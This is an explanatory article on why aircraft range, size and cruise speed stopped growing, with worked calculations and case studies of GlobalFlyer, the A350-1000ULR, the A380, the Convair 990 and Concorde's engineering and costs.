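The next two records were set by aircraft built only for that purpose. Burt Rutan designed Voyager, a light propeller aircraft, to fly around the world without landing or refuelling. His brother Dick Rutan and Jeana Yeager did so between 14 and 23 December 1986, according to *Voyager Circumnavigates the Globe Without Refueling* (Broyles, 2023). They averaged less than 190 km/h. Fuel made up about 72 percent of the aircraft's take-off weight.

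GlobalFlyer, a single-engined jet, took this approach further. Smithsonian magazine's *When Steve Fossett Became the Magellan of the Skies* describes a 4,000-pound aircraft with a 114-foot wingspan and a 3-by-7-foot cockpit. In February 2006 Fossett took off alone from Florida with 18,000 pounds of fuel and landed in England 76 hours and 45 minutes later with about 200 pounds left, according to AIN's *In solo global odyssey, Fossett's 26,389 miles is longest nonstop flight* (2006). A fault kept the cockpit at 130 °F (54 °C) early in the flight. AIN's headline distance, about 42,470 km, is longer than the official record because FAI's *Steve Fossett (USA)* lists the course as ending at Shannon in Ireland.

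GlobalFlyer flew almost four times as far as the example jet in the first section because 82 percent of its starting weight was fuel, which left room for one person and no cargo. It weighed about 22,000 pounds at the start and 4,200 at the end, so the logarithm in the Breguet equation is ln(22,000 / 4,200), or 1.66. Dividing the distance by 1.66 gives about 25,000 km for the rest of the equation, (V / c) × (L / D), compared with 27,000 km for the example jet. By this measure GlobalFlyer was no more efficient than a large airliner, since its slender wing only made up for its lower speed.

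Nobody has broken the record in the 20 years since. A pilot who has already flown around the world has little reason to pay for a slightly longer flight.

### The geographic ceiling on airliner range

The maximum useful range is lower for airliners. The Earth's circumference is about 40,000 km, so no two places are more than about 20,000 km apart by the shortest route. An airliner that could fly that far with a full load and some margin for headwinds, detours and reserves could link any two airports in the world, so airlines would gain almost nothing from more range.

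Airliner range has grown slowly and steadily to near this ceiling. According to the IPCC, it rose from about 5,000 nautical miles (9,300 km) in the era of the Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, to more than 8,000 (14,800 km) in the 1990s. Airbus (2026) gives 9,100 nautical miles (16,900 km) for its current A350-1000. The A350-1000ULR, a long-range version for the Australian airline Qantas, should reach almost 10,000 nautical miles (about 18,500 km). That is 93 percent of the geographic ceiling and twice the range of the 707-era jets. Over the whole period, range grew by about 1 percent a year, while cruise speed hardly changed.

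The ULR gains its last 1,000 nautical miles from an extra 20,000-litre fuel tank and a higher take-off weight (Airbus, 2026). That much fuel weighs about 16 tonnes, or 8.6 kg per extra kilometre, which is close to the example jet's burn of about 9 kg per kilometre.

In July 2026 an A350-1000ULR flew 23,155 km from Melbourne to Toulouse in 24 hours and 24 minutes (Thome, 2026, *Airbus A350-1000ULR for Qantas breaks world distance record*). The pilots took an indirect route over the Pacific, North America and the Atlantic. The flight was 7 percent longer than the previous airliner record, which a Boeing 777 set in 2005. Only 13 people were on board, so the flight is weak evidence of the aircraft's range with a commercial load, but it shows that the aircraft can stay in the air long enough to reach any point on Earth.

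As of November 2026, no airline flies non-stop from Sydney to London. Qantas expects its first ultra-long-range A350 in April 2027 and plans a daily service from October 2027, according to CAPA's *Airbus confirms new record for longest commercial airliner flight with Qantas A350*. McGowan (2026) writes in *Qantas locks in launch date for Sydney-London nonstop flights* that airlines have wanted such a flight for nearly a century. The longest service in early 2025, Singapore to New York, covered about 77 percent of the greatest possible distance between two points on Earth.

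Cost limits how many flights like this airlines will offer. On the figures for the example jet, flying 18,500 km non-stop and ending the cruise at 200 tonnes takes 197 tonnes of fuel. Stopping halfway to refuel reduces this to two loads of 82 tonnes, or about 163 tonnes, because the aircraft doesn't carry fuel for the second half during the first. The non-stop flight burns 20 percent more fuel, which passengers have to pay for. Qantas is fitting its A350-1000s with only 238 seats, 58 of them in first and business class, while a typical A350-1000 has 350 or more. CAPA's *Qantas sets the stage for Project Sunrise* describes an aircraft with a high proportion of premium seats that will not replace one-stop flights.

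Engineers can legally exceed the geographic ceiling, but extra range loses its value once an aircraft can reach everywhere. A faster flight, by contrast, always saves some time, even if the saving shrinks as speeds rise.

### Size

| Year | Aircraft | Take-off weight | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1905 | Wright Flyer III | 0.39 tonnes | |
| 1913 | Sikorsky Russian Knight | 4.1 tonnes | 29% |
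| 1929 | Dornier Do X | 56 tonnes | 16% |
| 1947 | Hughes H-4 Hercules | 181 tonnes | 6.5% |
| 1970 | Boeing 747-200B | 352 tonnes | 2.9% |
| 1989 | Antonov An-225 | 640 tonnes | 3.2% |

The number of seats followed a similar pattern. The biplane airliners of 1919 carried about a dozen passengers and the first 747s carried about 366 in a typical layout, an increase of nearly 7 percent a year. The Airbus A380, which entered service in 2007, seats about 525 in a typical layout, so growth after the 747 slowed to 1 percent a year.

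Scaling up an aircraft is difficult because its weight grows faster than its wing area. If a designer multiplies every length by k, areas grow by k² and volumes by k³. With the same materials and proportions, weight follows volume, so

weight / wing area ∝ k³ / k² = k

An aircraft twice as long, wide and tall weighs eight times as much but has only four times the wing area, so each square metre of wing has to support twice the weight. Because lift grows with the square of speed, the aircraft has to take off and land 1.41 times as fast, which requires a much longer runway. The stress in the wing also doubles. Eight times the force acts at twice the distance from the fuselage, so the bending effect is 16 times as large, while the enlarged structure can resist only eight times as much at the same stress. The designer has to thicken the structure, which adds more weight.

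Stronger materials, better wing flaps and longer runways offset much of this for decades. The Do X and the H-4 avoided the runway problem by taking off from water. Later designers could also make the wing larger than proportional scaling would give, although this made it heavier. A 747 scaled up to 640 tonnes would have about 760 square metres of wing, but the An-225 had 905.

Soviet engineers designed the An-225 to carry their space shuttle and finished only one, which later hauled oversized cargo. Fighting near Kyiv destroyed it in February 2022. Engineers could build aircraft much heavier than any airliner, but the market for them was tiny.

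Airports limit aircraft size more strictly than physics does. The largest standard category that airports plan for covers wingspans under 80 metres, and the A380's is 79.8 metres. A larger span would have reduced the drag from producing lift, and matching the slender proportions of the A350's wing would have required almost 90 metres. But airlines could then have used the A380 only where airports had moved gates and widened the space around taxiways. This limit is partly economic, because airports could rebuild if enough large aircraft used them.

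### Why Airbus stopped building the A380

Airbus launched the A380 in 2000, when past trends seemed to favour larger aircraft. The IPCC had just reported that average aircraft size on routes across the Pacific had risen steadily for 20 years. Airbus expected airlines to want more than a thousand very large aircraft, mostly to carry more passengers between crowded hub airports, but it delivered 251 A380s. In February 2019, after Emirates, the A380's largest customer, cut its order by 39, Airbus announced that it would end production. It delivered the last A380 in December 2021.

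The A380 worked well technically, but airlines found it hard to fill. Suppose a 500-seat aircraft costs $150,000 to fly on a route and a 320-seat aircraft costs $96,000. Both cost $300 per seat. But on a day with 300 passengers, the larger aircraft costs $500 per passenger and the smaller one $320. The larger aircraft does better only on days when more than 320 people want to travel. On those days, an airline with smaller aircraft can add a second flight, which gives passengers a choice of times.

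The A380 could not reliably match its rivals' cost per seat. It had four engines, while newer long-range airliners had two, which are cheaper to maintain. Regulators had gradually allowed twin-engined aircraft to fly farther from the nearest airport, so these aircraft could cross oceans directly between smaller cities. Airbus had also given the A380 a wing large enough for a longer version that it never built, so every A380 carried extra weight.

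Emirates, which took nearly half of all A380s, could fill them because so many of its passengers change planes in Dubai. Several other airlines retired theirs during the pandemic, while some that had parked them brought them back when travel recovered and new aircraft arrived late. The A380 could therefore make money on some busy routes, but there were too few such routes to keep it in production.

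## Airliner speed from the DC-3 to the Boeing 707 and the Convair 990

Between 1928 and 1962, the cruise speed of leading airliners rose nearly sixfold, from about 155 to 885 km/h. Over the next 56 years it rose by about 2 percent. Most of the table's figures up to 1967 come from Loftin. For the 707 and the DC-8, the table gives the speed with the lowest cost per mile, which is lower than the maximum cruise speed.

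| In service | Aircraft | Engines | Cruise speed | Mach | Seats | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1928 | Ford Trimotor | Piston | 155 km/h | 0.13 | 13–15 | 900 km |
| 1936 | Douglas DC-3 | Piston | 298 km/h | 0.25 | 21 | 2,400 km |
| 1952 | DeHavilland Comet 1A | Jet | 789 km/h | 0.74 | 44 | 2,800 km |
| 1955 | Lockheed Super Constellation | Piston | 533 km/h | 0.47 | 91 | 4,000 km |
| 1962 | Boeing 707-320B | Jet | 885 km/h | 0.83 | 189 | 10,000 km |
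| 1967 | Douglas DC-8 Super 63 | Jet | about 885 km/h | 0.83 | 259 | 7,900 km |
| 2018 | Airbus A350-1000 | Jet | 900 km/h | 0.85 | 350 or more | 16,900 km |

The ranges up to 1967 are approximate and leave out reserve fuel.

From the DC-3 to the 707, cruise speed grew by about 4 percent a year. AVweb's *Is Supersonic Just A Loser?* notes that the DC-3 doubled the Trimotor's speed, the last piston airliners almost doubled it again, and the Comet added nearly 50 percent. The 707 was 12 percent faster than the Comet. AI Impacts' study of Atlantic crossings lists a 1979 record for subsonic airliners, set in an aircraft from 1965.

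The most economical cruise speed of jet airliners has hardly changed since the 707, though some comparisons suggest that airliners have become slower. Drela's answer for MIT School of Engineering gives 525 knots (972 km/h) for the 707 and 480 to 510 knots (889 to 945 km/h) for the jets of 2009. The 707 figure, however, is close to the aircraft's maximum cruise speed, which Loftin puts at 593 mph (954 km/h).

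Airlines also gained more from added seats than from higher speed. *Technological Change and Productivity Growth in the Air Transport Industry* (Rosenberg, Thompson and Belsley, 1978) measures an airliner's productivity as its speed times its passenger capacity. By that measure, the 707-320B was 27 times as productive as the DC-3, because it flew three times as fast and had nine times as many seats.

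### How jets raised cruise speed

Shock waves on the propeller blades, which had ended the gains in the piston speed record, also limited the speed of airliners. The tips of an airliner propeller 4.6 metres across, turning 1,000 times a minute, circle at 241 metres per second. At the Super Constellation's cruise speed and height, their total speed, including the aircraft's forward motion, is Mach 0.91. At the 707's cruise speed and height, it would be Mach 1.16. Bringing it back to Mach 0.91 would require the propeller to turn less than half as fast, and it would then need larger or additional blades and heavier gearing to deliver the same power.

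Soviet engineers partly achieved this with the Tupolev Tu-114, which had swept wings and four gas-turbine engines, each driving two propellers that turned in opposite directions. According to Loftin, it carried 220 passengers at 478 mph (769 km/h), or 87 percent of the 707's economical cruise speed.

Piston engines were also too weak. A 707 weighing 136 tonnes with a lift-to-drag ratio of 18 needs about 7.6 tonnes of thrust, and supplying that at 885 km/h takes about 24,000 horsepower. The Super Constellation's four engines together produced 13,000 horsepower at full power. Piston engines delivered at most about one horsepower per pound of engine weight, so adding more of them would have made the aircraft much heavier.

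The 707 cruised 66 percent faster than the Super Constellation, and the lift formula splits this gain into three factors:

- The 707 cruised at 35,000 feet instead of 23,000, where the air is about 36 percent less dense. This accounts for a 25 percent increase in speed.
- Fully loaded, it had 38 percent more weight on each square metre of wing, for another 18 percent.
- It flew with a lower lift coefficient, for the remaining 13 percent.

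The 707 had flaps on both the front and back edges of its wings to keep its landing speed down. Its stalling speed, the lowest at which the wings could hold it up, was only 21 mph higher than the Super Constellation's. It still needed about 10,000 feet of runway to take off, and many airports had to lengthen their runways.

Swept wings delayed the rise in wave drag to higher speeds. In the simplest theory, if drag starts to rise steeply at Mach 0.70 on a straight wing, it does so at about Mach 0.75 with the Comet's 20 degrees of sweep and at about Mach 0.85 with the 707's 35 degrees. Real wings gain somewhat less, but the Comet cruised at Mach 0.74 and the 707 at Mach 0.83.

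Flying high also required a pressurised cabin. At 40,000 feet, the Comet kept its cabin at the air pressure found at 8,000 feet, so the air inside pushed outwards with a force of nearly 6 tonnes on each square metre. Piston airliners such as the Constellation already had pressurised cabins, but they flew lower, so their cabins had to withstand less force.

The Comet began the first scheduled jet service in May 1952, from London to Johannesburg. A year later it cut the journey from London to Tokyo from 85 hours to 36. At its cruise speed it would have covered the 10,200 miles in about 21 hours, but its short range required at least five stops. Then three Comets broke up in flight, and airlines withdrew the type in 1954. Investigators found that repeated pressurisation had cracked the cabin's metal. An improved Comet returned in 1958 but could not compete with the 707, which entered service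 that year.

It was not yet obvious that jets would succeed. *The Jet Makers*, a history of the American aerospace industry from 1945 to 1972, reports that in 1954 the industry expected initial sales of only about 50 jet airliners, and Lockheed believed that jets would make up 1 percent of the airliners in service by 1965. It also reports that Douglas took 200 orders for piston airliners in the first half of 1955.

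### When speed lowered the cost per seat

Boeing expected the 707 to do three times the work of a DC-6, a four-engined piston airliner, at twice the operating cost. According to *The Jet Makers*, it did five times the work. If Boeing's cost estimate was right, flying one seat for one mile cost 40 percent as much as on the DC-6. The saving came partly from the 707's speed and partly from its bigger cabin and more reliable engines.

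Airlines did not have to choose between speed and economy when they bought their first successful jets. The American government had also indirectly paid for much of the development. Boeing had learned to build large swept-wing jets by making bombers. During the Korean War its profits were taxed at an effective 82 percent, so each dollar it spent on the prototype reduced its after-tax profit by only 18 cents. The air force then ordered a tanker based on the same prototype, and Boeing used the tanker's production tools for the 707. Even with this help, Boeing did not break even on the 707 until 1964.

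### How an airline chooses its cruise speed

An airline that wants the lowest cost has to balance fuel against time. Leaving out costs that do not depend on speed,

cost per km = p × f + h / V

where p is the price of fuel per kilogram, f the fuel burned per kilometre, h the hourly cost of the crew, maintenance and aircraft, and V the speed. Flying faster always reduces the second term. Once wave drag sets in, it increases the first term by more.

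The table applies this to a jet like the example in the first section, which burns about 9 kg of fuel per kilometre. The hourly cost is $5,000, and the fuel figures assume that drag rises steeply above Mach 0.85.

| Mach | Speed | Fuel per km | Cost per km, fuel at $0.80/kg | Cost per km, fuel at $0.40/kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 859 km/h | 9.1 kg | $13.10 | $9.46 |
| 0.83 | 880 km/h | 9.1 kg | **$12.96** | $9.32 |
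| 0.85 | 901 km/h | 9.3 kg | $12.99 | **$9.27** |
| 0.87 | 922 km/h | 9.9 kg | $13.34 | $9.38 |
| 0.89 | 943 km/h | 11.2 kg | $14.26 | $9.78 |

Halving the price of fuel raises the cheapest cruise speed only from Mach 0.83 to Mach 0.85. With fuel at $0.80, the hourly cost would have to rise nearly fourfold, to about $19,000, before Mach 0.87 became the cheapest. Drag rises so steeply with speed that large changes in prices change the cheapest speed only slightly.

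The Boeing 707's most economical speed was 550 mph at 35,000 feet (Mach 0.83), and its maximum cruise speed was 593 mph at 30,000 feet (Mach 0.87). On the 2,475-mile flight from New York to Los Angeles, the higher speed would save about 20 minutes. Airlines could therefore fly slightly faster without buying a new aircraft, if they were willing to burn more fuel.

How fast an airliner needed to be also depended on its routes. The French Caravelle, a short-range jet, had only 20 degrees of wing sweep and an economical cruise speed of 488 mph. Its wing let it use small airports, which mattered more than saving a few minutes on a short flight.

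### Competition when airlines could not set their own fares

Until 1978, a federal agency called the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) regulated fares on flights between American states and decided which airlines could fly each route. An airline with slower aircraft could not simply charge less. If travellers value their time at $50 an hour, a flight that takes 45 minutes longer has to be $37.50 cheaper to be as attractive. When fares are the same, the slower airline loses those passengers unless it offers something else or buys faster aircraft.

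*The Jet Makers* describes how this forced airlines to replace their fleets at the same time. Pan American ordered 45 jets in 1955, and its rivals followed. Delta's president, C. E. Woolman, complained of buying "airplanes that haven't been fully designed, with millions of dollars we don't have". About three-quarters of passengers were businessmen, and many had employers who paid for their tickets, which made speed easier to sell.

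Regulation left some room for cheap fares. In 1948 Capital Airlines fitted 50 percent more seats and cut fares by a third, so a full aircraft brought in the same revenue. The CAB approved this reluctantly and other airlines objected, but coach fares spread because they attracted new passengers.

The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 phased out the CAB's control over fares and routes. Bauer (1988), in *TFP Growth, Change in Efficiency, and Technological Progress*, writes that the act unleashed market forces. Airlines could now offer slower or less comfortable flights at lower prices, and new airlines could enter the market to do so. According to the Cato Institute's *Airline Productivity under Deregulation*, productivity at the large American airlines grew by 2.6 percent a year from 1970 to 1975 and by 4.9 percent a year from 1976 to 1980. Deregulation can explain only part of the improvement,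 because the second period began more than two years before the act. Loftin reports that the growing commuter airlines bought propeller aircraft with straight wings, some with fixed landing gear, because low costs mattered more to them than speed.

The plateau was already 18 years old when deregulation strengthened the case for cheap flying, so deregulation did not start it. Weak competition on speed cannot explain why it began either, because airlines had strong reasons to want a faster aircraft around 1960, and one manufacturer tried to build one.

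### The Convair 990

Convair, a division of the American weapons manufacturer General Dynamics, entered the jet market with the 880, a medium-range airliner. It promised Howard Hughes, the industrialist who controlled the airline TWA, that it would sell the 880 to nobody else for a year. Hughes then took a year to raise the money for TWA's aircraft. Meanwhile, Boeing offered the 720, a smaller version of the 707, and United Airlines chose it over the 880.

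Convair tried to recover with a faster aircraft. According to Yesterday's Airlines' *Blue Streak*, American Airlines wanted an all-first-class service across the United States that would beat its rivals by at least 45 minutes. In November 1958 the airline ordered 25 of the aircraft that became the 990, with options for 25 more. Convair guaranteed a cruise speed of 635 mph (1,022 km/h), nearly 100 mph faster than other jets. It also accepted 25 old piston airliners in part payment at more than twice their market value, which cut the real price of each 990 to about $3.5 million.

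According to Machat (2015), in *The Need For Speed (Or Not)*, the 990's wings were swept 39 degrees, compared with 35 on the 707. Convair also mounted four long pods, which held fuel, on the wings' trailing edges to apply the area rule, which the NASA engineer Richard Whitcomb had developed. Near Mach 1, wave drag depends on how smoothly an aircraft's total cross-section changes from nose to tail. The cross-section shrinks quickly behind the thickest part of the wing, and the pods made that change more gradual by adding area there.

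Test flights of the Convair 990 began in January 1961. The outer engines soon began to shake on their mountings, and drag was higher than Convair had predicted. Time reported that year that General Dynamics might cancel the aircraft. Its speed was only 584 mph, and even at that speed Convair could not promise that it would cross the country without refuelling.

In September 1961 American cut its order to 20 and took a discount of $300,000 on each of the first 15. It could return them all unless Convair raised the speed to at least 620 mph. Convair reshaped the engine mountings and added fairings, smooth covers that reduce drag. Reports of the improved aircraft's cruise speed range from 615 mph, in Yesterday's Airlines, to 621 mph, in Plane & Pilot's *Convair 990*.

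The next table shows what these speeds would mean between New York and Los Angeles, ignoring wind, climb and descent.

| Aircraft | Cruise speed | Flight time | Time saved compared with the 707 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Constellation | 331 mph | 7 h 29 min | |
| Boeing 707, economical | 550 mph | 4 h 30 min | |
| Convair 990, as tested in 1961 | 584 mph | 4 h 14 min | 16 min |
| Convair 990, improved | 615 mph | 4 h 1 min | 29 min |
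| Convair 990, as promised | 635 mph | 3 h 54 min | 36 min |

The first jets saved three hours on this route. The 990 could save at most another half hour, and only by burning far more fuel. Yesterday's Airlines reports that the 990 could reach its top cruise speed only at about 21,500 feet, where it would use almost twice as much fuel as at its economical altitude.

At 35,000 feet, 635 mph is Mach 0.96, where wave drag would be enormous. In the warmer air at 21,500 feet, the same speed is only Mach 0.90, but that air is more than 60 percent denser, which increases friction drag.

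As a rough estimate, suppose an economical crossing took 9,000 gallons of fuel at 10 cents a gallon, which is plausible for the time. Doubling the fuel would have added $900, or $15 for each of 60 passengers. Since the faster flight saved 36 minutes, they would have been paying $25 per hour saved, about ten times an American factory worker's hourly wage. Savings on crew and aircraft time would have covered some of this, and a few executives might have paid the rest. But the 990 could not have flown the route non-stop while burning twice as much fuel.

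American introduced the 990 between New York and Chicago in March 1962 and never used it for its planned service. On that route of about 740 miles, even the improved version would save only 8 minutes over an economical 707. American began selling its 990s in 1965 and flew the last of them in 1968. The aircraft were strong and reliable, and the Spanish charter airline Spantax later made good use of them.

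### Why the 990 failed

Convair built 65 of the 880 and 37 of the 990. Estimates of its total loss on the two vary widely. HistoryNet gives $185 million but notes that some estimates are far higher, while Time reported $470 million in 1962. General Dynamics (1990) itself put it at $433 million, or about $4.2 million for every aircraft built, which is more than American Airlines paid for each 990.

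The missed speed guarantee only partly explains the weak sales. Continental and Pan American chose the Boeing 720 before the 990 had flown, when Convair was still promising 635 mph. Swissair and the Scandinavian airline SAS were the only other airlines to sign up early for the 990. *The Jet Makers* concludes that even at its design speed, the 990 had too small an advantage over the 707 and DC-8 to win many customers.

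The Convair 990's cabin had five seats in each row instead of six, which reduced drag but left fewer passengers to share the cost of a flight. Loftin notes that the plane carried less than the 707 and DC-8 and lacked the range for most intercontinental routes. Its General Electric engines put off airlines that already maintained engines from Pratt & Whitney, the main supplier.

The 990 also arrived late. Airlines had bought too many aircraft in the late 1950s and needed few more in 1961. Convair had counted on the 990's turbofans, early versions of the fuel-saving fan engines on modern airliners, to give it an advantage. Pratt & Whitney then found a way to convert its existing engines into turbofans. American Airlines upgraded all its 707s and 720s, and the 990 lost much of its technical lead before it entered service.

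Poor management made the losses much larger. Convair signed the contract with American without the approval of General Dynamics' board, and it skipped the prototype to save time. Boeing had spent $18 million on a prototype for the 707, according to Time's *Jet Albatross*. In 1961 alone, Convair's jets cost $116 million more than expected, partly because the 990's wings tended to vibrate dangerously. Time estimated that General Dynamics could have limited its loss to perhaps $100 million by leaving the market after the 880. If so, the decision to continue caused about three-quarters of the loss.

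Building an airliner at the usual speed did not guarantee a profit either. By 1961 Douglas had sold 172 DC-8s and spent $292 million developing them, and it had not recovered that money when it failed in 1966. Three American manufacturers were competing for a market that could comfortably support one or two. A slower 990 would probably have lost money too, though Convair would have avoided the cost of trying to add the last 50 mph.

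Mismanagement and a crowded market therefore mostly explain why the loss was so big. The low sales had more to do with the aircraft itself, which offered a small gain in speed but had fewer seats and a higher fuel bill. With more careful management, Convair might have delivered 635 mph on time, but the 990 would still have been only 15 percent faster than an economical 707. Its failure is good evidence that airlines would not pay much to save half an hour, but weak evidence about what they would pay to halve the flight time.

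## Concorde, 1962 to 2003

Concorde halved the flight time between Europe and New York, so unlike the Convair 990, it could test what people would pay for a large gain in speed. It carried passengers at about Mach 2 from January 1976 to October 2003, and no airliner since has been as fast. British Airways made money on it for years, but only after taxpayers had covered the cost of developing and building it. In AI Impacts' series of Atlantic crossings, Concorde's 1973 crossing at 1,035 knots was 19 years ahead of the earlier trend.

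### A treaty with no way out

American manufacturers took most of the market for jet airliners after the Comet's accidents. *Supersonic Cruise Technology* (McLean, 1985), a history of NASA's research in the field, suggests that Britain and France hoped to break this near-monopoly by going supersonic. In March 1959 a committee of British government and industry engineers recommended a 150-seat airliner that could cross the Atlantic at 1,200 mph or more.

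British ministers knew that Concorde might lose money. Owen's *Concorde* (2002) combines a short history with the record of a 1998 seminar of people who had worked on the project. In November 1962, Owen writes, a cabinet committee felt that the proposal could not be justified on normal economic grounds. Neither the manufacturers nor BOAC, the state airline that later became part of British Airways, would put in their own money. The cabinet approved the proposal anyway, expecting development to cost £150 million to £170 million, and France agreed to pay half.

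The treaty the two governments signed that month had no clause allowing either to leave. Aubrey Jones, who had proposed the partnership to the French while minister of supply, later explained that he had wanted a project the Treasury would find difficult to cancel. Britain's new Labour government tried to cancel Concorde in 1964, but France refused. Prime Minister Harold Wilson later wrote that the International Court would almost certainly have made Britain pay half the cost and get nothing in return.

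By 1974 most potential customers had gone. Eileen Denza, then a Foreign Office lawyer, told the seminar that the government's lawyers now thought Britain could withdraw. Britain stayed in for political reasons and for prestige. Wilson and the French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, agreed to finish 16 production aircraft and build no more. In 1973 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee had noted that the governments had committed themselves to the whole project all at once, with no points at which they could stop.

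### A wing and engines for Mach 2

The thin, sharply swept wing that suits supersonic cruise gives little lift at low speeds. Some early research pointed to a 300,000-pound aircraft that could carry only 15 passengers across the Atlantic (AIN, 2003). Engineers solved the problem with the slender delta, a wing shaped like a long, narrow triangle. At low speed the pilot raises the nose, and air spilling over the leading edges rolls up into two steady vortices above the wing. The low pressure inside them adds lift. Concorde pitched up so far for landing that the crew had to lower its hinged nose to see the runway.

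A jet engine's compressor works smoothly only if the air reaches it well below the speed of sound. Concorde's intakes slowed the air with a series of shock waves, and a digital control system kept these in the right place by moving ramps inside the intake. Slowing the air also compresses it. In the ideal case, bringing it to rest multiplies its pressure by

(1 + 0.2M²)^3.5

which is 7.8 at Mach 2 but only 1.6 at Mach 0.85. HAW Hamburg's *Data for some civil gas turbine engines* gives a pressure ratio of 11.3 for Concorde's Olympus engine at cruise, so the intake and compressor together could raise the pressure about 80-fold. High compression lets an engine turn more of its fuel's energy into useful work.

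Owen reports that the intakes and exhaust nozzles accounted for 92 percent of the thrust at Mach 2, compared with less than 20 percent at take-off. Compressed air pushes forwards on the intake walls where the intake widens towards the engine. The burning fuel supplies the energy, but most of the thrust would be lost without a good intake.

The intakes were probably the hardest part of Concorde to get right. If the airflow broke down, the engine surged and sent a pressure wave of about three atmospheres forwards. One surge on a prototype tore off part of an intake ramp. Concorde needed about 5,500 hours of test flying, including more than 400 on the intake controls alone, while the Boeing 747 needed less than 1,500 hours in total.

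Concorde's crew used reheat, the British name for an afterburner, for take-off and again for the climb through the high drag near Mach 1. According to *The big 3 components of supersonic aircraft* by Boom Supersonic, which is developing a supersonic airliner called Overture, reheat at take-off added 17 percent to thrust and 78 percent to fuel consumption. The crew switched it off at about Mach 1.7, and Concorde could then hold Mach 2 without it.

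The Soviet Tupolev Tu-144 looked much like Concorde and flew first, on 31 December 1968, but its turbofan engines, unlike Concorde's engines, needed reheat throughout the cruise. Jean Rech, a French engineer on Concorde, put the Tu-144's range at about half of Concorde's. One Tu-144 crashed at the Paris air show in June 1973, and the type carried passengers only briefly, in 1977 and 1978.

Concorde's fuel also kept it in balance. As an aircraft goes supersonic, the centre of lift moves backwards, which tips the nose down. The crew countered this by pumping fuel towards the tail during acceleration, because using the control surfaces on the wing would have added drag. They pumped the fuel forwards again before landing. The fuel also absorbed heat from the cabin, the engine oil and the hydraulic system. Rech recalled that after three hours at Mach 2 it could not absorb any more heat without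 clogging the fuel injectors.

### Why aluminium meant Mach 2

Talks in 1960 about a joint British and American project failed largely because American officials preferred an all-steel aircraft that could fly at about Mach 3. The British wanted aluminium, which is cheap, light and familiar but weakens when hot.

Concorde's designers cut its cruise speed from the original target of Mach 2.2 to just over Mach 2 to limit heating, according to *Concorde An Engineering Failure*. The air at the nose would have reached 153 °C at Mach 2.2, compared with 124 °C at Mach 2.04. Even at the lower speed, the skin reached about 100 °C, and the aircraft stretched about eight inches on every flight.

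At Mach 3, temperatures on the aircraft would have reached 333 °C. Sid Swadling, who had worked on Concorde's structure, thought British engineers might have managed the metals, with difficulty, but probably could not have made seals, fuel-tank sealants and electrical insulation that lasted. The extra speed would also have saved less time. On a 5,500 km flight, going from Mach 0.85 to Mach 2 saves about three and a half hours, and going from Mach 2 to Mach 3 saves only another 52 minutes.

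### Where the fuel went

In steady flight, an aircraft's fuel consumption per seat is

fuel per seat per km = c × W / (V × (L / D) × seats)

with the same symbols as in the Breguet equation. The table uses this to compare Concorde with the Boeing 747-100, which entered service in 1970. Concorde's specific fuel consumption comes from HAW Hamburg, and its lift-to-drag ratio is at the top of the range that McLean gives for supersonic designs of the 1960s. The 747's weight comes from an answer by user14897 on an aviation forum. Its lift-to-drag ratio and specific fuel consumption are assumed values, typical of large jets of the time.

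| | Concorde | Boeing 747-100 | Effect on Concorde's fuel per seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mach number | 2.0 | 0.85 | |
| Lift-to-drag ratio | 7.5 | 17 | |
| Mach × lift-to-drag ratio | 15.0 | 14.5 | × 0.96 |
| Specific fuel consumption, per hour | 1.19 | 0.63 | × 1.89 |
| Seats | 100 | 366 | |
| Take-off weight | 185 tonnes | 333 tonnes | |
| Take-off weight per seat | 1.85 tonnes | 0.91 tonnes | × 2.03 |
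| **All factors together** | | | **× 3.7** |

Concorde and the 747 each burn almost 14 kg of fuel per kilometre at full take-off weight. Concorde has 100 seats and the 747 has 366, so Concorde burns about 3.7 times as much per seat. An enthusiasts' page, *CONCORDE SST*, lists Concorde's fuel economy as 17 passenger-miles per gallon, or 0.13 kg per passenger-kilometre, which is close to the 0.14 kg per seat-kilometre calculated here.

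Concorde's speed almost exactly made up for its drag, so the gap seems to come about equally from the engines and its greater weight per seat. But this split makes the engines look worse than they were, because specific fuel consumption measures fuel per hour, and Concorde flew more than twice as far in an hour as the 747. A tonne of fuel could supply a tonne of thrust for about 1,780 km on Concorde and about 1,430 km on the 747. Concorde's Olympus engines turned about 41 percent of their fuel's energy into propulsion, compared with about 33 percent for the 747's engines. Leeham News' *Bjorn's Corner* (2018) calls the engine's data antiquated but warns that it is hard to beat.

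Concorde's engines were efficient per kilometre flown, but its drag was high, so each tonne of the aircraft needed more than twice as much thrust as a tonne of 747.

Drag also explains much of Concorde's small payload. Passengers and their bags made up only 6 percent of its take-off weight, compared with 12 percent for a full 747 with the same allowance per passenger. By the Breguet equation, a 5,500 km cruise at Mach 2 burns 34 percent of Concorde's starting weight. With the 747's lift-to-drag ratio, it would burn 17 percent. The difference is about 32 tonnes of fuel, nearly three times Concorde's payload. The empty aircraft made up 42 percent of its take-off weight, compared with 49 percent for the 747, so a heavy structure does not explain the small payload.

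The 747 could carry cargo too. Gordon Lewis, a former technical director at Rolls-Royce, told Owen's seminar that payload typically makes up about 20 percent of a subsonic airliner's weight. At that share, the 747 would use about a sixth as much fuel as Concorde for each tonne carried.

Concorde had no range to spare, so any shortfall meant carrying less payload. Lewis said that a 1 percent rise in fuel consumption meant five fewer passengers.

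The crew could not save fuel by slowing down, either. A wing designed for Mach 2 performs poorly at lower speeds, and *The Supersonic Conundrum* puts Concorde's best subsonic lift-to-drag ratio below 11.5, compared with 19 for the Airbus A380. In *Posts about: "Fuel Burn"*, forum contributor CliveL writes that Concorde flew about as far on a given amount of fuel at Mach 0.93 as at Mach 2. Concorde usually had to stay subsonic over land, where it lost its speed advantage but was still expensive to fly.

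### Ten times the first estimate

By 1973 the estimated development cost had reached £1,065 million. San José State University attributes about a third of the increase to inflation, a fifth to errors in the first estimates and a third to additional work. Much of that work was redesign. The French had wanted a medium-range version, which the partners dropped, and the long-range version kept getting heavier and needing more thrust. The engine came from a British bomber, the TSR-2, and when the government cancelled the bomber in 1965, the Concorde programme had to pay the whole cost of developing the engine.

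Owen puts Concorde's final cost at more than £1,700 million, about ten times the first estimate, and the British taxpayer's share at about £880 million. McLean's dollar figures also rise tenfold, from $400 million in 1965 to about $4 billion in 1977. Inflation exaggerates the overrun, since British prices roughly tripled between 1962 and 1976. But even if the governments had spent all the money at 1976 prices, the real cost would have been more than three times the first estimate.

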